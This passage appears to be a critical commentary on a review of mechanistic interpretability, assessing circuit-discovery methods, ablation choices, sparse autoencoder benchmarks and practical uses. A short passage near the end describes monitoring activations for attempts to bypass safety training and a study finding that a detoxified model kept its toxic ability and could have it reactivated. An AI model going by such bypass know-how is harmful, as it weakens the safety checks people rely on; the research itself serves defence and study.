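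The role of the feed-forward sublayers is another gap in the explanation. Removing any one after the first did little harm, but removing all of them after the first left the model unable to do the task. Wang and colleagues also could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do.

The circuit helped Wang and colleagues predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by ruling out repeated names, repeating both names should cause errors. They added "Mary had a good day" between the two parts of the example, and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence was about John instead, the rate was only 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. This is good evidence that detecting duplicates matters, although Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found the failure without the circuit.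 The S-inhibition heads also began attending to the second "Mary", which the circuit had not covered. Rai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso that found, more generally, that circuit discovery methods generalise poorly to adversarial examples.

Causal scrubbing is a stricter check. The researcher hypothesises which activations should matter for a behaviour, then resamples the others. If the output changes, the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete. Miller and colleagues note that the full procedure separates every path from input to output. It is often impractical because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

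### Automating the search

Path patching by hand is slow. If the nodes are the attention heads, the feed-forward sublayers, the input and the output, GPT-2 Small has 11,611 edges, because each component can read what every earlier one added to the residual stream. Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), which Arthur Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, works backwards from the output. It ablates one edge at a time and permanently removes it if the chosen measure changes by less than a threshold. This saves human effort, but every edge still requires its own run of the model.

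Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects together, using two forward passes and one backward pass. For an edge that carries the activation e, the estimated effect on the measure L is

effect ≈ (e_corrupt − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

where the gradient ∂L/∂e is how fast L changes as e moves away from its clean value. The estimate fails if L is flat near that value but changes further away. Suppose L = max(0, e), with e = −1 in the clean run and e = 3 in the corrupt run. The true effect is 3, but the gradient at −1 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect.

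EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient along the path from clean to corrupt. In this example, the gradient is 0 for the first quarter of the path and 1 for the rest, so the average is 0.75. Multiplying by the distance of 4 gives the correct answer, 3. In practice, EAP-IG samples a few points along the path, which takes more compute than EAP but far less than testing each edge.

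Rai and colleagues rate ACDC as faithful but computationally intensive, EAP as efficient but less faithful, and EAP-IG as both efficient and faithful. Their table also lists ACDC as "computationally efficient", presumably by comparison with patching by hand. The table is too generous in giving no limitation for EAP-IG, which is still an approximation and, like the others, can only find the circuit that a particular kind of ablation defines.

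Miller and colleagues demonstrated this dependence with a tiny transformer that was compiled from a known program rather than trained. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Resampling leaves that information intact, so the edge seems unnecessary, while zero ablation destroys it, so the edge seems essential. Conmy and colleagues had scored ACDC and two other methods against a "correct" circuit that assumed zero ablation, although the methods used or approximated resampling. When Miller and colleagues scored the methods against the correct circuit for resampling, all three recovered it perfectly.

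### Unstable scores and rival circuits

The same problem affects faithfulness scores. Miller and colleagues identified six choices in an ablation experiment, including whether to ablate nodes or edges, what to replace them with, and which token positions to ablate. Seven earlier studies had each used a different combination.

They then retested the IOI circuit, for which the original method had given 87%. Ablating edges at specific positions matches Wang and colleagues' hypothesis most closely, but it gave a median well over 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than the full model did. Ablating every token position lowered the scores. The order of the arithmetic also mattered. Suppose the full model's lead is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's lead is 2 on both. Averaging the leads first gives 2 ÷ 2.5, or 80%. Taking the percentage for each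 prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%.

An average can also hide failures on individual prompts. The middle half of the IOI scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues advise researchers to report their procedure precisely and to check the worst cases as well as the average. The 87% is therefore best read as the result of one test, not as the share of the behaviour that the circuit explains.

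More than one explanation may get a perfect score. Méloux and colleagues trained a small feed-forward network on XOR, a function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. With two hidden layers of three neurons each, the network was small enough to check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. Each had on average 536 consistent interpretations, where an interpretation assigns a logic gate such as AND or OR to each neuron. They also started with two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network that responded to interventions as the algorithms predicted. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether.

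Méloux and colleagues found that the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several functions reduced the number but still left multiple interpretations. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the final layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

None of these networks was a transformer, and the circuits were counted using only a test of faithfulness. Wang and colleagues' completeness and minimality tests might rule out many of the 85 XOR circuits. But the rival algorithms had also passed tests based on intervention, so causal evidence does not guarantee a unique answer. Méloux and colleagues accept that this may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a model, though it matters more to someone who wants to know which algorithm the model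 runs.

A model may also use several mechanisms at once. Rai and colleagues cite studies of modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) in which small models ran different algorithms in parallel, and how these interacted depended heavily on architecture and training settings. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues found that language models recall facts by adding the outputs of several independent mechanisms, each of which may be too weak to recall the fact alone. A researcher who stops at the first circuit that works would then have only part of the explanation.

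### Larger models and less human labour

Most of the circuits that Rai and colleagues list come from GPT-2 Small or toy models. The exceptions include a study of arithmetic in Llama 3 8B and a 2023 study of multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. Larger models take more computing power to study, and their mechanisms may also be more complicated. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 Medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly affected the output, but some of them did not attend to either name.

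Anthropic's attribution graphs are a more ambitious attempt, extending circuit tracing to a model in commercial use. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feed-forward sublayers of Claude 3.5 Haiku with transcoders whose features people could label. They then traced how these features influenced one another and the output on a single prompt, and tested the results by intervening on the original model. The graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. The method also takes attention patterns as given, so it would not explain why the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit attend to the second "John".

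Human labour is the other bottleneck. ACDC and EAP can find important edges, but someone still has to look at the heads, guess what they do and design a test. Rai and colleagues call for automated hypothesis generation, perhaps with human oversight. An agent built on a language model could do this job, but it is hard to tell whether such an agent has discovered anything. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the IOI circuit, lists specific heads and cites published work and tutorials for them. An agent that already knows the literature could name the right heads without running any experiments, so reproducing a famous circuit is weak evidence that it could find a new one.

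## Evidence from benchmarks, comparisons between models and practical use

Researchers can apply what they learned from GPT-2 Small to larger models only if those models have similar features and circuits. In 2024, Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models trained from different random starting points and found that only 1–5% of neurons were universal. Features could still be universal, because many neurons are polysemantic and two models could spread the same features over their neurons differently.

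Later studies compared SAE features instead and, according to Rai and colleagues, found a high degree of similarity across models with different architectures, sizes and training. This result is hard to interpret without first knowing how similar two SAEs trained on the same model are, because SAEs are unstable even on a single model.

The evidence on circuits is also mixed. Several language models contain induction heads, duplicate-token heads and successor heads (which turn an item such as "Monday" into the next one, "Tuesday"). Jack Merullo and colleagues found that the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) shares heads with a circuit for naming an object's colour. Curt Tigges and colleagues found that the specialised heads for IOI emerge in models of different sizes after roughly the same amount of training text.

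By contrast, Zhong and colleagues found that two models with different starting points can develop qualitatively different circuits for modular addition. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues found the same for group composition, which includes tasks such as combining two rotations of a square. Both counterexamples come from small networks trained on one mathematical task, and several algorithms may solve such a task equally well. Models trained on ordinary text might vary less. For now, a circuit found in a small model is best treated as a hypothesis about a larger one. Researchers can use it to decide which heads to look for, but they still have to repeat the interventions on the larger model.

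### Isolating a chosen concept

The benchmark section in version 4 of the review covers attempts to compare methods on the same models and data. Three of the benchmarks test whether a method can isolate a concept that the researcher has already chosen. In *CausalGym* (2024), Aryaman Arora, Dan Jurafsky and Christopher Potts used linguistic tasks and found that distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns directions that produce an intended effect, did better than probing. They added control tasks to make the comparison fairer, since a sufficiently flexible method might produce the effect regardless of what the model represents.

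RAVEL, which Jing Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, also checks for side effects. Suppose a researcher copies part of the activation for "Tokyo" into the activation for "Paris" to make the model treat Paris as a city in Japan. The model should change its answer about the country but still say that people in Paris speak French. DAS again ranked first, ahead of SAEs and probes.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) included part of RAVEL in *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark), a broader comparison on models with up to 8 billion parameters. For each task, they wrote a simple algorithm that the model might use and tested whether a method could find the algorithm's variables in the model. In two-digit addition, one variable is the carry, which is 1 for 17 + 25 and 0 for 30 + 47. If a method has found the right features, copying their values from the second run into the first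 should remove the carry and change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of cases in which the model gives the predicted answer.

These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers:

| What the researchers swapped | Position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question | Continent of a city | Carried one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions found by DAS | 77 | 75 | 54 |
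| Selected coordinates of the activation | 66 | 68 | 47 |
| Selected SAE features | 58 | 64 | 38 |
| The whole activation | 46 | 53 | 35 |

DAS had an advantage because it learns its directions from examples of the intended effect. SAE features did no better than plain coordinates, which is the fairer comparison because the researchers trained a mask to choose which ones to swap in both cases. Rai and colleagues call these coordinates "individual neurons", but Mueller and colleagues use "neuron" for any activation coordinate, including those in the residual stream. Residual-stream coordinates need not mean anything, so the result is worse for SAEs than the phrase "individual neurons" suggests.

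Rai and colleagues also treat Mueller and colleagues' result as evidence about open-ended feature studies, which goes beyond what it shows. Mueller and colleagues chose the variables in advance and used them to train the mask. Their result counts against SAEs as a way to isolate a known concept, but it doesn't show how well SAEs help people find concepts they hadn't thought of.

A low score can also mean that the hypothesis is wrong. No method reliably found a variable for the carried 1, and on Gemma 2 2B the scores were at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no such variable, or may encode it non-linearly.

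In November 2025, a month after version 4 of the review, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) reported in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that a non-linear extension of DAS, the previous best method, had raised the scores on Llama from 75 to 84 for a city's continent and from 58 to 70 for its country. The extension did not help with the carried one in arithmetic. They warn that a very flexible non-linear method could learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model.

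### Ranking sparse autoencoders

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, compared over 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight measures. At the usual levels of sparsity, Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries together, ranked first on five measures. They reconstructed activations less well than TopK SAEs. Rai and colleagues summarise this as the best overall performance, but Karvonen and colleagues reject a combined score because any weighting of the measures would be arbitrary. The ranking also depended on the language model, since on one of the five measures Matryoshka SAEs had an advantage in Gemma 2 2B but not in the much smaller Pythia 160M.

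That measure is spurious correlation removal (SCR). Researchers train a classifier on biased data, such as biographies in which every doctor is a man, then remove the SAE features most closely associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. Another of the five, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), involves removing the features for one class, such as a profession. This should make the probe for that class worse without affecting the probes for other classes.

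*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits six measures of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and recommends abandoning two of them, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP). Chanin, who had co-authored SAEBench, ran each measure five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. When TPP removed 50 features, the average score was 0.094, and the scores of two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 for one run of each to separate them reliably. When SCR and TPP removed 500 features, the scores fell as the SAEs trained, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

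This leaves Matryoshka SAEs with three of their five wins. One is on absorption, a defect they are meant to reduce, and Chanin did not audit that measure. Another is on RAVEL, whose main score was among the most repeatable. The third is on sparse probing, which trains a classifier on a few SAE features. The single-feature version of this measure was too noisy to rank similar SAEs. When Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants from three different seeds, a different variant scored best with each seed.

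A newer version of sparse probing, based on work by Kantamneni and colleagues, was the most reliable measure in the audit. It uses 113 datasets instead of 5. Even so, it separated variants of one design poorly. Of the 34 scores Chanin calculated for the four Matryoshka variants, only seven clearly differed between variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Small improvements on SAEBench are therefore weak evidence that one SAE is better than another.

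Artificial data avoids some of this noise because the true features are known. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generate activations from features that are linear by construction but overlap, occur together and form hierarchies, as they probably do in language models. They describe the benchmark as a lower bound, since a design that fails under these favourable conditions is unlikely to work on a real model, and even one that succeeds may not. The Matching Pursuit SAE reconstructed the activations better by exploiting noise from superposition, without learning the true features.

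### Circuits with known answers

Benchmarks for circuit discovery also use models whose circuits are already known. Tracr compiles a human-written program into a transformer, while InterpBench trains a transformer to implement a chosen circuit. Rai and colleagues report that ACDC, which tests edges one at a time, and EAP-IG, which estimates their effects from gradients, do best on such models. They add that the results may not carry over to ordinary models. A compiled model runs one clean algorithm, so tests on it may not include the backup heads and parallel mechanisms that complicate circuits in language models.

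Mueller and colleagues tested methods on both kinds of model, although their main comparison leaves out ACDC. For ordinary models, where nobody knows the correct circuit, they measured faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the difference in logits between two possible answers, C is the circuit, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. If f = 1, the circuit gives the correct answer the same logit advantage over the other answer as the full model does. They calculated f for circuits of many sizes, starting with 0.1% of the model's edges, and averaged its distance from 1. This avoids judging a method by one circuit of an arbitrary size.

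They also report the average of f itself. A circuit with f = 1.2 favours the correct answer more strongly than the full model does, which raises the average but counts as an error of 0.2 in the distance. The distance is the better measure for explaining the whole computation, including heads that make the correct answer less likely.

| Method | Finding the known circuit in InterpBench (higher is better) | Distance for IOI in GPT-2 Small (lower is better) | Distance for IOI in Qwen 2.5 0.5B (lower is better) |
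|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, varying the inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, varying the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Exact patching did worse than random scores on InterpBench but best on GPT-2 Small. The input version of EAP-IG did slightly worse than plain EAP on InterpBench, yet Mueller and colleagues found it the best method on average across the ordinary models. The InterpBench results come from only one model with a known circuit, and exact patching was so slow that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples. Still, someone who chose a method by its InterpBench score could easily have chosen the wrong one for an ordinary model.

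The evaluation also favours methods that ablate components as it does, by inserting activations from another prompt. Methods that did this during their search found better circuits than those that used averages. Mueller and colleagues expected this result, which fits the earlier finding by Miller and colleagues that the "correct" circuit depends on the kind of ablation.

In the 2025 shared task, two teams improved on these results by averaging the scores of several methods or discarding edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples, but the gains were uneven. The method that discarded unstable edges had a distance of 0.01 for IOI in Qwen, but 0.45 for multiple-choice questions in Llama, compared with 0.13 for EAP-IG. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method is clearly the best.

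The benchmark results are the best comparative evidence in the review, but they have had almost no effect on its conclusions. Rai and colleagues left the closing discussion nearly unchanged from an earlier version. Its passage on benchmarks still names only RAVEL and Tracr, although the new section a page or two earlier describes MIB and SAEBench. The discussion also recommends attribution patching as promising without mentioning that EAP-IG, a refinement of it, had already performed better.

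### Practical uses and their baselines

Rai and colleagues write that most mechanistic interpretability studies demonstrate applications only on toy tasks and do not compare them rigorously with other methods. Critics call the focus on simple behaviours "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there.

When researchers have compared SAEs with other methods, SAEs have often done worse. Chanin cites Kantamneni and colleagues among studies that question the quality of SAEs compared with supervised methods. Mueller and colleagues cite similar findings from AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for steering (changing activations to control a model's output), where SAEs performed poorly against simple alternatives. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that baselines beat SAEs on several of their own tasks. On their version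 of RAVEL, for example, a supervised method scored 0.87, while Chanin later measured 0.71 for a widely used SAE.

SAEs did better in one comparison, where a probe could use only a few inputs. The probe was more accurate with SAE features than with coordinates of the residual stream, where it scored 0.65. This result doesn't necessarily conflict with MIB's, because the MIB mask could select any number of coordinates. An SAE may therefore concentrate more of a concept in one feature, which makes the activations easier to read, without making the concept easier to change in isolation.

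Knowledge editing is one of the better-known applications. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used activation patching to locate the components that store a fact, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. They then updated only those components' parameters so that the model placed the Space Needle in Paris. Such edits could help correct outdated facts. But a successful edit doesn't show that finding the right components was necessary, unless editing other components works less well.

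SHIFT, a method by Samuel Marks and colleagues, makes more direct use of human understanding. People inspect the features in a classifier's circuit and remove those that are irrelevant to its task, such as gender in a classifier of professions. The classifier then generalises better. SCR automates this method by replacing human judgement with a fixed rule for choosing features, so SCR's failure as a measure is not evidence against SHIFT. SHIFT's main weakness is that researchers have tested it in only a few domains.

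Some AI safety researchers hope to list all of a model's features and check for dangerous ones. Templeton and colleagues found features related to unsafe code and bias, and changing them affected the model's output. Rai and colleagues note that nobody had identified the circuits that use these features. Other researchers monitor activations for directions linked to truthfulness, refusal or attempts to bypass a model's safety training. This requires neither a complete list of features nor a full circuit, so it may be easier to put into practice.

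Interpretability has also helped explain why safety training can fail. Andrew Lee and colleagues studied a model trained to be less toxic and found that it had kept the ability to produce toxic text. It had learned to bypass the parts associated with toxicity, which could be reactivated. Testing the model's outputs alone could not have revealed this mechanism.

### Explanations for people who work with AI

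Rai and colleagues also hope that mechanistic explanations will help people make decisions with AI. Earlier experiments used feature attribution, which highlights the input words that most influenced an answer. In most of the studies they cite, these explanations did not improve the performance of human-AI teams, which did worse than the AI alone. Rai and colleagues suggest that highlighted words reveal too little about how the model reached its answer.

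This may be part of the reason, but a more detailed explanation might not help. If the AI is usually more accurate than the person, the team does worse whenever the person overrules a correct answer. The explanation has to help people recognise the AI's mistakes, and a diagram of 26 attention heads could be harder to use for that than a few highlighted words.

Rai and colleagues argue that mechanistic interpretability could provide "the most faithful explanations" because it relies mostly on causal techniques. However, some of the methods they review are not causal. They call probing "inherently correlational", and the logit lens reads an activation without intervening on it. Even the causal methods can produce several incompatible explanations of the same behaviour.

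Rai et al.'s main example of successful collaboration is SHIFT, in which people repaired a classifier before anyone used it. The feature-attribution experiments, however, measured decisions that people made with an AI's help. To test directly whether mechanistic explanations improve such decisions, researchers would need to give all participants the AI's answers but only some of them the explanations, then compare how often each group accepts correct answers and rejects wrong ones.
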